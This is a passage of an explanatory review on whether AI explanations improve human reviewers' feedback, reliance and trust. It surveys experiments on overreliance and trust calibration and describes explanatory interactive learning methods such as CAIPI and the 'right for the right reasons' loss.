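# Do explanations improve human feedback on AI proposals? Evidence on feedback quality, team results and trust

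## What is compared and how outcomes are measured

Many AI systems produce outputs that a person must approve before they take effect. The person accepts, rejects or corrects each output, which may be an email label, a suggested diagnosis, a plan or an action. Designers often attach an explanation, meaning some information about why the system produced the output, hoping it will help people judge the output better. For more than a decade, researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction have run experiments to test whether explanations have this effect, and whether systems that learn from those judgements improve as a result.

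Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, trained a classifier to sort emails into "hockey" and "baseball", and asked crowd workers to imagine that they were testing it on their boss's inbox. Some participants saw only the text of each email and the predicted label, while others also saw three words highlighted in the text. These were the words with the largest absolute difference between their probability in baseball emails and their probability in hockey emails. In a hypothetical email about a goalkeeper's contract, the classifier might correctly predict "hockey", with "goalie", "season" and "Toronto" highlighted. Because Toronto also has a baseball team, a participant could tell from the highlights, but not from the correct label alone, that the classifier depends on a word that may cause errors in other emails.

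The classifier had learned from 16 emails and correctly classified 76.5% of a test set. Each participant reviewed 20 emails, five of which had wrong labels, so there were errors to catch whether or not they saw highlights.

The predicted label is the *proposal*, and the person who judges it is the *reviewer*. The highlighted words are the *explanation*, which in other systems may be a chart of feature weights or a written rationale. *Decision feedback* accepts, rejects or corrects the proposal ("this one is about baseball"). *Explanation-based feedback* addresses the system's reasons, for instance "ignore the word Toronto". Machine-learning papers often call these instance-level and feature-level feedback, respectively. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) use another email example in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* to show the limits of correcting only the label.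 A user can tell the system that a colleague's message about baseball is personal and not work, but has no direct control over which inputs the system will use to reach that answer next time. The system may learn to rely on the colleague's name instead of the references to baseball.

### Seeing reasons and correcting reasons

An explanation can help in two ways that researchers often treat as one. A reviewer may give better decision feedback after reading it. A reviewer may also respond to the explanation itself, for example by marking a word as irrelevant, which provides information that no label contains. An experiment can support one of these claims even if the other is false.

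If reading the highlights helps by itself, a designer can add them and keep the existing accept and reject buttons. But if the benefit comes from marking words, highlights alone achieve little, and the system also needs an interface for corrections and a learning algorithm that can use them.

Smith-Renner and colleagues varied explanations and feedback independently. Half of their 180 participants saw the classifier's reasons as highlighted words. Within each half, a third gave the model no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its labels, and a third named three words that ought to count, along with the topic those words indicate. Some participants therefore gave reasons without seeing the classifier's, while others saw its reasons but could not correct them. The researchers mostly measured attitudes such as frustration, trust and expected improvement. They never fed the feedback into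 the model, so the experiment cannot show which kind of feedback yields a better classifier.

An earlier, much-cited experiment let participants train the model, but changed both the explanations and the feedback participants could give. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client and sorts messages into folders. Forty participants saw which words drove each prediction and could add words, remove them or change their importance. The 37 participants in the control group saw no explanations and could only label messages. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the explanations, the word controls or the combination. Kulesza and colleagues combined the two because, they argue, people ignore explanations when the benefit of attending to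 them is unclear, but will pay attention to an explanation they can act on. They may well be right. If so, the effects of explanations and controls depend on each other, and only an experiment that tests each separately as well as both together could show it.

### Correcting a decision and retraining a model

Feedback can also improve results in two ways. In immediate correction, the reviewer overrides the wrong label on an email. This benefits only that email, so the natural measure is the accuracy of the final decisions on the reviewed cases. In retraining, the model learns from the feedback, and the benefit appears in its later predictions. This is measured by the updated model's accuracy on cases the reviewer never saw.

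Explanation-based feedback has almost no effect on immediate correction. Striking out "Toronto" doesn't change a label that is already right, so it helps only if the classifier then treats other emails differently. A reviewer who trusts the highlights too much may accept a wrong label, yet on the next email mark a misleading word and so prevent a dozen later errors. A reviewer can also do well at immediate correction but make the classifier worse, because a wrong label that counts as only one error at first can distort the training data.

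Good feedback may also fail to improve the model. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge from census records whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, and retrained a model after every answer. Based on an earlier simulation in which every answer was correct, they expected 20 more labels to raise accuracy by 10% to 20% for a model that had started from two labelled examples, but by much less for one that had already learned from about 200. A reviewer could therefore catch every error the later model made and still barely improve its accuracy. A null result for retraining at that stage would be weak evidence about the quality of the reviewer's judgements.

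Studies also differ in which cases reviewers see. Ghai and colleagues used active learning, a method in which the algorithm picks the examples for a person to label, usually those on which the model is least certain. Reviewers in such a study see harder cases and less reliable proposals than usual, so deferring to the model causes more errors than it would on typical cases. Readers therefore cannot infer how explanations affect training labels from a study of immediate correction on typical cases, or how well reviewers caught errors from a retrained model's high score.

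### Why the comparison needs a proposal-only group

To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers need a *proposal-only condition*, in which people see the same cases and the same proposals as the explanation group, errors included, but no explanations. If a study instead compares reviewers who see only emails with reviewers who also see labels and highlights, and the second group is more accurate, the labels alone could account for the whole gain. When people are randomly assigned to see the proposals with or without explanations, the difference between the groups estimates the effect of the explanations.

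Some studies compare explanations with a stricter baseline than the AI's recommendation alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help a human-AI team outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Its comparison group saw the AI's confidence (for example, "62.7%") next to each recommendation. Most models can generate a confidence score, and the score tends to track the chance of error. If an explanation improves results over a bare recommendation but not over one shown with a confidence score, it adds little that the simpler display could not.

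A third group, which sees no proposal, is used to measure how well people do alone. Ghai and colleagues also included this group because they were worried about *anchoring*, in which the system's output pulls the reviewer's judgement towards it. A prediction and its explanation might each cause anchoring, and comparing two groups cannot separate their effects because anyone who sees the explanation has also seen the prediction. The researchers assigned participants to label records with no prediction, with a prediction, or with a prediction and a chart of the features behind it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used the same three groups for a decision with no retraining, in which people judged from photographs whether a meal exceeded a given percentage of fat.

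The group without proposals also helps measure *overreliance*, which means accepting a proposal that is wrong, more accurately, because some people would have made the same mistake unaided. In an invented example, reviewers label emails that the classifier got wrong. Reviewers who work alone mislabel 15% of them, those who see the classifier's label accept it on 40%, and those who also see highlights accept it on 55%. Of the 55% overreliance rate with explanations, 15 points are errors that reviewers would make unaided, the label adds 25 points, and the highlights add another 15.

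*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) applies this logic to court rulings against parties who have not responded to a claim. It counts a case as over-reliance only if assisted reviewers followed an incorrect recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the answer right. By that count, over-reliance appeared across legal requirements but affected few cases for any one of them, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed it.

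Many experimenters get the same information by asking each participant for an answer before revealing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and found this two-step procedure in 20. Researchers can then see who changed a right answer to a wrong one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out two drawbacks in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. People may anchor on their own first answer, and in many workplaces nobody records an independent judgement before the system's recommendation appears. Using a separate group without proposals avoids both problems, but requires more participants and gives only averages.

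### Complementary performance and trust calibration

A team of a person and an AI achieves *complementary performance* when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Results can look very different depending on which of these two baselines a researcher picks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. For the 171 results that included a score for the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever partner was better.

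The same analysis found larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This is only mildly encouraging for explanations, because Vaccaro and colleagues were comparing experiments with different tasks, participants and systems, and they treat the association as exploratory. People alone are also the easier baseline to beat. An experiment with a proposal-only group tests more directly whether explanations cause an improvement, even if it covers a single task.

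Trust should be measured separately from reliance because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a reviewer short of time may accept output from a system they distrust. *Trust calibration* is the match between a reviewer's trust and how good the system is, so a general rise in trust does not show that explanations helped. Ghai and colleagues tested calibration by showing each participant an early, weak model and a later, stronger one. If explanations calibrate trust, they should widen the gap between participants' trust ratings of the two models.

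Trust ratings also can't replace measures of accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations that listed a meal's main ingredients with explanations that showed similar meals. Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar meals.

Even a direct count of wrong acceptances combines two kinds of error, according to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). A reviewer may misjudge how often the AI is right, or may judge that correctly but make poor use of the information about the case at hand. Telling reviewers the AI's past accuracy might correct the first error, while an explanation of a single proposal is aimed mainly at the second.

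### Accuracy in a two-option task

When there are only two options, as with hockey and baseball, rejecting a wrong label leaves the right one. Team accuracy then follows from three numbers:

team accuracy = p × (share of right proposals accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong proposals overridden)

Here p is the AI's accuracy, the proportion of its proposals that are right. Schoeffer and colleagues state the same identity as percentages of all cases, with final accuracy equal to the percentage of correct acceptances plus the percentage of correct overrides. In a task with four options, a reviewer can reject one wrong answer and choose another, so the last term must count only overrides that choose the right answer.

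The two shares correspond to standard measures. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of written AI analyses in decision-making, defines overreliance as the fraction of the AI's wrong decisions that the participant matches, and underreliance as the fraction of its right decisions that the participant departs from. The share of wrong proposals overridden is one minus overreliance, and the share of right proposals accepted is one minus underreliance.

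Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers who see only the AI's proposals accept 90% of the correct ones and override 40% of the wrong ones. Adding explanations makes both correct and wrong proposals more convincing, so reviewers now accept 95% of the correct ones and override 20% of the wrong ones. The table shows the outcome for three levels of AI accuracy.

| AI accuracy (p) | Condition | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals overridden | Agreement with the AI | Team accuracy |
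|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Proposal only | 90% | 40% | 81% | 75% |
| 0.7 | With explanation | 95% | 20% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.8 | Proposal only | 90% | 40% | 84% | 80% |
| 0.8 | With explanation | 95% | 20% | 92% | 80% |
| 0.9 | Proposal only | 90% | 40% | 87% | 85% |
| 0.9 | With explanation | 95% | 20% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

At p = 0.8, accuracy is 80% both without explanations (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72 + 0.08) and with them (0.76 + 0.04). With explanations, reviewers keep four more right labels per 100 emails but also let through four more wrong ones. The same change in behaviour lowers accuracy from 75% to 72.5% at p = 0.7, where there are more wrong labels to let through, and raises it at p = 0.9.

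At p = 0.9, explanations raise the team's score by making reviewers interfere less, but the AI alone would score 90%, so removing the reviewers would raise the score more. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern throughout the earlier studies they tabulated. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the team with explanations 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%.

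Agreement with the AI rises in every pair of rows, including by 8 points at p = 0.8, where results do not improve. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the same agreement rate can go with very different levels of accuracy. If an AI is right on 70% of cases and the reviewer accepts 70% of its proposals, final accuracy can be anything from 40%, if every rejected proposal was right, to 100%, if every rejected proposal was wrong.

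They also consider a reviewer who cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones and accepts the same share of each. If the AI is right more than half the time, this reviewer's expected accuracy rises with the share accepted. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, accepting 90% of proposals instead of half raises expected accuracy from 50% to 74%, even though the reviewer is no better at spotting wrong proposals. Such a reviewer's expected accuracy cannot exceed the AI's. To beat the AI, a reviewer has to reject wrong proposals at a higher rate than right ones, and an explanation helps with that only if it changes the two rejection rates by different amounts.

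Researchers therefore need to report acceptance separately for right and wrong proposals. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments because they measured appropriate reliance, yet only 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. The separate rates matter most when accuracy does not change. In *From Text to Trust*, participants predicted incomes and criminal reoffending with an AI's help, and some also received analyses written by a language model. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, so they probably had little effect on reliance in either direction. If the study had reported only accuracy, its result would also have been consistent with the 80% rows of the table, where reviewers miss twenty percentage points more of the AI's errors.

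## How explanations change the feedback reviewers give

Reviewers who see an explanation may change both the labels they choose and the reasons they give for them.

In *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect the reasons reviewers give. In their randomized online experiment, all participants gave feedback on an image classifier's predictions, but only the treatment group saw explanations. The explanations made people engage more, and the reasons they gave more closely resembled the AI's reasoning. The degree of resemblance also varied with confidence.

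Explanations may not increase engagement in other settings. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study of decision support in which many participants unexpectedly spent little time on the explanations. One plausible reason for the difference is that Buck and colleagues asked for feedback that could address the AI's reasoning, which fits Kulesza and colleagues' argument that people attend to explanations they can act on.

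### When reviewers repeat the AI's reasons

Feedback that resembles the AI's explanation could be better or worse for it. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "boat" mainly because of the water around it. A reviewer working alone might point to the hull and the mast. If the reviewer sees the water highlighted and then lists water as a reason, the feedback confirms the classifier's mistake. But on a photo of a bird, the highlight might teach the reviewer to notice a distinctive beak they would otherwise have overlooked. Measuring how closely people's reasons match the AI's can't distinguish these cases. That requires an independent standard, such as regions an expert marked without seeing the model's output.

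A hypothetical example shows what is lost when reviewers copy the model. Suppose a model and a reviewer each judge whether a region of an image is relevant to the image's label. The model is right about 70% of regions, unaided reviewers are right about 80%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 62% of regions (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and when they agree they are right 90% of the time (0.56 / 0.62). In 24 of every 100 regions, the reviewer corrects an error by the model.

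If reviewers copy the model on a random half of the regions, agreement rises to 81%, but the answers they share with the model are now right only 78% of the time (0.63 / 0.81). Valid corrections fall from 24 to 12. Reviewers' own accuracy drops only five points, to 75%, so checking their accuracy alone would miss most of the damage.

With a better model, copying can make the feedback more accurate. If the model were right about 90% of regions, the same habit would raise reviewers' accuracy from 80% to 85%. Per 100 regions, reviewers would correct four model errors instead of eight, but they would also make nine mistaken corrections instead of 18. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how well the training process can separate good corrections from bad ones.

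Explanations may influence people's own judgments as well as the reasons they state. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly. Participants predicted better when they also saw the picture's "nearest neighbours", the images that the classifier represents as most similar to it. But the researchers also found signs that the neighbours influenced how participants themselves classified the picture, and described these people as "mechanomorphized". It may be hard to help people understand a model better without also leading them to think like it.

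### What people write about a model's reasons

Ghai and colleagues examined such feedback in more detail in an income-prediction experiment. They analysed results from 36 crowd workers in three groups of 12. One group saw no prediction, one saw only the prediction, and one saw the prediction with a bar chart of the features behind it.

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. For each record, the chart showed the five features with the most influence, measured as the person's value on the feature times the model's weight for it. Green bars marked features that raised the predicted chance of earning more than $80,000, and red bars marked features that lowered it. Another bar showed the base chance, and this bar was negative because most people earn less than that. Participants first did 20 practice cases and learned the true answers. They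 then labelled 20 records for an early model and 20 for a later one, in random order.

The chart group wrote 258 comments on the explanations over 480 trials. About 45% contained too little information to use, often just agreement or disagreement with the model. The other 142 were usable, or about three for every ten trials. In 81 of these, participants asked to change how much a feature counted, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". In another 28, they asked to remove a feature, add one or reverse the direction of a feature's effect. In the rest, they compared features, described how features combine, questioned the model's overall logic or noted that its explanations had changed. One participant pointed out that working hours matter less in farming and fishing, a relationship that separate weights for each feature cannot represent.

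People who saw only predictions mostly wrote about the person's job, for instance that craft repair was unlikely to pay more than $80,000. Those who saw the chart commented on a wider range of features, including age, marriage, race and gender. Someone who complains that the model gives marriage too much weight has taken the subject from the explanation but disagrees with it, so simple imitation doesn't account for these comments.

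The chart also limited what people discussed. The typical comment addressed one feature, and only one participant asked for a feature that the chart did not show. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar problem when it planted errors in the written reasoning that accompanied AI answers about 400 moral scenarios. Omissions were the most common error in real reasoning from the models it profiled. Neither people nor models reliably caught omissions, so feedback on an explanation is a poor way to discover what it leaves out.

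Ghai and colleagues also asked the chart group to rate each explanation. Ratings were higher when the model's prediction was correct. When people rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its explanation higher if the rejection was a mistake, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). A system might use a high rating as a sign that a rejection is doubtful. The researchers found no such difference among accepted predictions, so the ratings did not help identify the wrong ones.

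### Labels, knowledge and anchoring

The table shows the results for the labels and the models trained on them. "Change" is the percentage-point gain or loss in the model's test accuracy after 20 new labels.

| Stage | What reviewers saw | Model accuracy | Change | Agreement with model | Reviewer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | No prediction | 67.0% | +13.7 | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Early | Prediction | 64.2% | +11.7 | 58.3% | 62.1% |
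| Early | Prediction and chart | 64.0% | +11.8 | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Late | No prediction | 80.4% | +0.1 | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Late | Prediction | 80.8% | +0.2 | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Late | Prediction and chart | 80.3% | −0.2 | 60.0% | 55.0% |

The agreement rate of the group that saw no prediction is the baseline for measuring anchoring. In the early stage, agreement was 3.3 percentage points higher in the group that saw a prediction, and another 4.6 points higher in the group that also saw the chart. The groups ranked in the same order in the late stage. The differences are small, and so is the experiment. Each group gave 240 labels per stage, so 4.6 points is 11 labels.

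The averages don't show that the chart's effect depended on *task knowledge*, which Ghai and colleagues measured by accuracy on the practice cases. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the chart made people with high task knowledge label more accurately and those with low task knowledge less accurately (p = 0.03 for the interaction). It also made the less knowledgeable reviewers more likely to be wrong when they agreed with the model (p = 0.05). The researchers had expected people who knew less to benefit more. They suggest that people need knowledge to recognise faulty reasoning, and that without it a chart mainly makes the prediction more convincing.

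This account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Splitting 12 people by knowledge leaves about six in each group. The researchers also examined three personal characteristics across several outcomes and dropped interactions that were not significant, which makes chance findings more likely.

*Tell me more, tell me more* (Förster, Broder and colleagues, 2025) reports a less worrying pattern from a randomized experiment in which 573 people matched Street View pictures and received feedback from an AI. Explanations improved performance for people with more prior knowledge and for those with less. For those with less, the improvement came entirely from finding the feedback more informative. But the AI in this experiment was teaching people by giving feedback on their work, whereas in active learning people have to judge a model that may know very little.

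None of the differences in labelling produced a significant difference in the trained models, but model accuracy was not a sensitive measure of feedback quality here. In the early stage, labelling raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points, within the range expected from perfect labels, even though at least a third of the participants' labels were wrong. In the late stage, the model had little left to learn. A harmful effect on the labels could easily go unnoticed at either stage.

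### Trust, satisfaction and workload

After each stage, participants used five-point scales to rate their trust in deploying the model, their satisfaction with the task and their mental workload. Ghai (2023) gives the average ratings in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*.

| Stage | What reviewers saw | Trust | Satisfaction | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | No prediction | 3.14 | 4.23 | 2.08 |
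| Early | Prediction | 3.83 | 3.69 | 2.71 |
| Early | Prediction and chart | 2.42 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Late | No prediction | 3.00 | 4.18 | 2.25 |
| Late | Prediction | 2.71 | 3.63 | 2.67 |
| Late | Prediction and chart | 2.99 | 3.35 | 3.14 |

Only the chart group trusted the stronger model more than the weaker one. Its trust rating was 0.57 points higher for the stronger model, while the no-prediction group's was 0.14 points lower, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations help calibrate trust. The averages suggest that the chart did this by lowering trust in the weaker model, since trust in the stronger one was almost identical with the chart and with no prediction. People who saw predictions without reasons gave the weaker model the highest trust rating in the table. With 12 people in a group, their higher trust in the weaker model may be partly chance,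 but it does show that a prediction alone may reveal little about a model's quality.

Explanations also reduced what the researchers call "blind" trust among people with no knowledge of AI, who were very willing to deploy a model whose predictions they had never seen. Only 11 of the 36 participants had no knowledge of AI, so this result is even more tentative than the main one.

At both stages, the group that saw the chart had the lowest average satisfaction and the highest workload. Satisfaction was lower only among people with a low *need for cognition*, meaning a weak tendency to engage in effortful thinking. Workload was higher among people with some AI experience, perhaps because they examined the charts more carefully. A tool that needs thousands of labels may therefore leave some reviewers dissatisfied, even if its explanations give them a more realistic view of the model.

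### Teaching a robot by demonstration

In active learning, a reviewer who spots a weakness in the model can comment on it but can't pick a case that would correct it. Explanations might help more when reviewers can choose the cases.

Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, tested such a setting with 26 university staff and students. Participants taught a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid by steering it from starting squares they chose. After every five demonstrations, the algorithm inferred a reward for each square to account for the routes demonstrated so far, then used those rewards to compute how the robot should move from any square.

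One group then watched five simulated runs of what the robot had learned. The system chose these runs so that the mix of successes and failures roughly matched the mix across the grid. The other group saw such runs only after it had finished teaching. Both groups saw a performance score, the percentage of squares from which the robot would reach a goal.

Everyone who watched the runs during teaching got the robot to 100%. In the comparison group, six people used all ten rounds of demonstrations, and four of them never reached 100%. The group with explanations also achieved more per demonstration. After the first round, its members correctly predicted an average of 2.3 out of five of the robot's next moves, compared with 1.5 in the comparison group, and they were still ahead at the end (4.0 compared with 3.3).

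Participants' remarks suggest that explanations helped by showing people where to start the next demonstration. One person who received no explanations saw no change in the score and gave up. Another, who had watched the runs, realised that the robot was "not going to learn from one side" and needed examples from elsewhere. Gu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Sena and Howard, in which replays improved teaching only if they showed how well the robot generalised. Replays from places the person had already taught or had chosen did not significantly help.

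This is the clearest gain in feedback quality among these experiments, but it does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. The runs showed what the robot would do but not why, and the comparison group saw only a score. The equivalent in the income experiment would be closer to comparing a prediction with no prediction than to comparing a prediction with and without a chart. The performance score also counted any goal the participant had demonstrated, so it could reach 100% without the robot learning which goal the participant preferred.

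Unlike the income study, this one found no significant difference in mental demand or satisfaction. People who watched the runs predicted the robot's behaviour more accurately but did not say they understood it better, so a survey alone would have missed the main benefit.

### Rating and correcting language-model outputs

Language models can write fluent reasons for their proposals, but even labels without reasons can strongly influence reviewers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 350 crowd workers labelled quotations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they did make them more confident, and workers adopted so many of them that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers then used the assisted labels to evaluate language models, the models' scores went up. A test set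 that reviewers have partly copied from a model will overstate that model's performance.

An experiment reported by Megagon Labs separated the effect of a language model's label from the effect of its explanation. People re-labelled texts with no help, with the model's label, or with the label and a written explanation. When they judged how two sentences relate logically, they were most accurate with both the label and the explanation. When they judged the stance a text takes, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Wrong labels made people less accurate, and adding the explanation neither increased nor reduced that effect.

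A larger experiment at Google DeepMind varied the help in smaller steps. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check the facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgement. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people working alone. They showed different parts of its output to separate groups averaging 72 people.

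Only search results with selected evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden judgement was right, people who saw the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted people. When that judgement was wrong, the evidence did not detectably reduce accuracy (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and judgement raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% on the sentences it got right but significantly reduced accuracy on those it got wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

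On the sentences the assistant got wrong, raters who saw only its judgement were less accurate than unassisted raters, but not significantly so. Jain and colleagues tested each display against unassisted raters rather than against each other, so this result does not show that the reasoning created the overreliance. The stronger finding is that people benefited from material they could assess for themselves, such as quotations, which left them to reach their own conclusion instead of supplying one as the reasoning with a judgement did.

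Practice changed the results. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer helped, and showing the assistant's full output, including its judgement and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than working alone. This seems to conflict with the income study, in which the more knowledgeable reviewers gained from explanations, though the tasks differ and the assistant performed worst on these sentences. Still, the later round had about 470 people per condition, so it gives strong reason to doubt that skilled reviewers will generally benefit from seeing a model's reasons.

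The format of an explanation also affects feedback. In *What if you said that differently?* (2023), people corrected rationales, presented in various formats, that a question-answering model gave for wrong answers. The format affected how easily people could give feedback and how well the model could use it. People may not choose the most useful format, however. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of 50 people, simple step-by-step reasoning helped participants find errors better than the displays they preferred. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) shows that rationales can also persuade people to change their ratings of how plausible an answer is.

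One way to limit copying is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the model's output. Ghai and colleagues suggested this for explanations, and *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes an annotation project that does it with a language model's labels. Annotators marked what short texts reveal about the speaker. Their first labels were usually right, with precision above 90% for eight of the nine categories, but for many categories they found only about half of the relevant cases. The model caught some of the cases they missed, such as an Italian sentence complaining that a dish did not look vegetarian. Because the annotators had labelled the texts first, the project could count these omissions and keep a set of human labels that the model had not influenced.

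## Turning corrected reasons into a better model

When a model gives the right answer for a bad reason, correcting labels doesn't help, because no label is wrong. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. The images showed small discs of leaf lying on agar, a nutrient gel. One network, which also used light outside the visible range, reached 99% accuracy, although only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. When the researchers mapped which parts of each image drove the predictions, they found that the network identified infected samples by the gel instead of the leaf. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaves than under healthy ones.

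A reviewer who could only accept or correct labels would have accepted almost every prediction, and that feedback would not have changed how the network made them. More leaves prepared in the same way would not have helped either, because the network could still have predicted their labels from the gel. The reviewer needed a way to tell the network to ignore the background, which labels cannot express.

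Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built an artificial task that two different rules solve equally well. Their images are five-by-five grids of coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners match and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ, while in the other class neither is true. A classifier that checks only the corners will agree on every image with one that checks only the top row, so labelling more images cannot distinguish the two rules. The network they trained learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised it for using the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

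### The learning loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a general procedure for collecting such feedback, which they call *explanatory interactive learning*. It extends active learning and repeats five steps:

1. The algorithm chooses an unlabelled example.
2. The model predicts its label.
3. An explanation program shows the reviewer which parts of the example mattered most to the prediction.
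4. The reviewer corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation is not, the reviewer marks the parts that should not count.
5. The algorithm converts the answer into training material and retrains the model.

If both the label and the explanation are right, the reviewer does nothing. If the label is wrong, Teso and Kersting ask the reviewer only for the right label, even though the explanation must be faulty too.

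For the third step, Teso and Kersting used LIME, a program that makes many altered copies of an example, for instance with some words removed, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these predictions and shows the few components with the largest influence. Because LIME alters the copies at random, it can explain the same prediction differently on two runs, so they ran it ten times and kept the components that came up most often. Without such a precaution, a reviewer may correct a fault in the explanation that the model does not have.

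The choice of examples to correct also matters. Active learning favours uncertain cases, but a model may be very confident when it uses a shortcut. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that labels people in photographs as male or female. They corrected its explanations either for uncertain predictions or for correct predictions made with over 90% confidence. In all 11 pairs of settings that differed only in this choice, the areas the model relied on overlapped more with the person in the photograph when the corrected explanations were for confident predictions.

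The timing of explanations may matter too. Teso and Kersting warn in an earlier version of their work, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), that a barely trained model can produce arbitrarily bad explanations, which may draw the reviewer's attention to irrelevant details. They suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds of labelling. The drawback is that reviewers would then miss the bad early explanations, which most need correcting.

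### CAIPI: change the feature, keep the label

Once a reviewer has marked a component of an example as irrelevant, the algorithm has to make the model stop using it. Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, does this by adding training examples. For each marked component, it makes several copies of the original example, changes that component in each copy and keeps the label the same. Suppose a reviewer strikes out "Toronto" as a reason for filing an email under hockey. CAIPI might add one copy that mentions Boston, one that mentions Denver and one that names no city, all labelled "hockey". Because the city now varies while the label stays the same, the city becomes a poor predictor of the label.

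A linear classifier shows why this works. Let its score for an example be

score = w₁ × (relevant feature) + w₂ × (irrelevant feature) + b

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant. A support vector machine, the type of classifier that Teso and Kersting analyse, tries to give every training example a score at least a fixed distance on the correct side of zero. Take two copies of an example that differ only in the irrelevant feature, which is 0 in one copy and 5 in the other. If both copies lie exactly at the required distance, their scores are equal. The relevant feature's term and b are the same in both, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. That leaves 5 × w₂ = 0, so w₂ must be zero. Copies that lie further away do not constrain the weights so tightly, which is why the method reduces reliance on the irrelevant feature without always removing it.

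CAIPI works with any kind of model because it changes only the training data. But someone has to decide what a sensible change is, and swapping the background of a photograph is harder than swapping a city name. Satriani and colleagues inverted or distorted the colours outside the person's outline, which produces pictures unlike any the classifier would be given in use. Teso and colleagues point out that the altered copies also take up storage.

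### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues left the training examples as they were and changed what training tries to achieve. A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. Theirs has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{weights}}$$

Each part is a sum:

$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}$$

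$$L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\sum_{k}\frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{weights}} = \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the input features (such as pixels) and $k$ over the classes.
- $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ in example $n$.
- $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class.
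- $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the reviewer has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant in example $n$, and 0 otherwise.
- $\theta_i$ is one of the model's adjustable weights, and $i$ runs over all of them.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third parts count.

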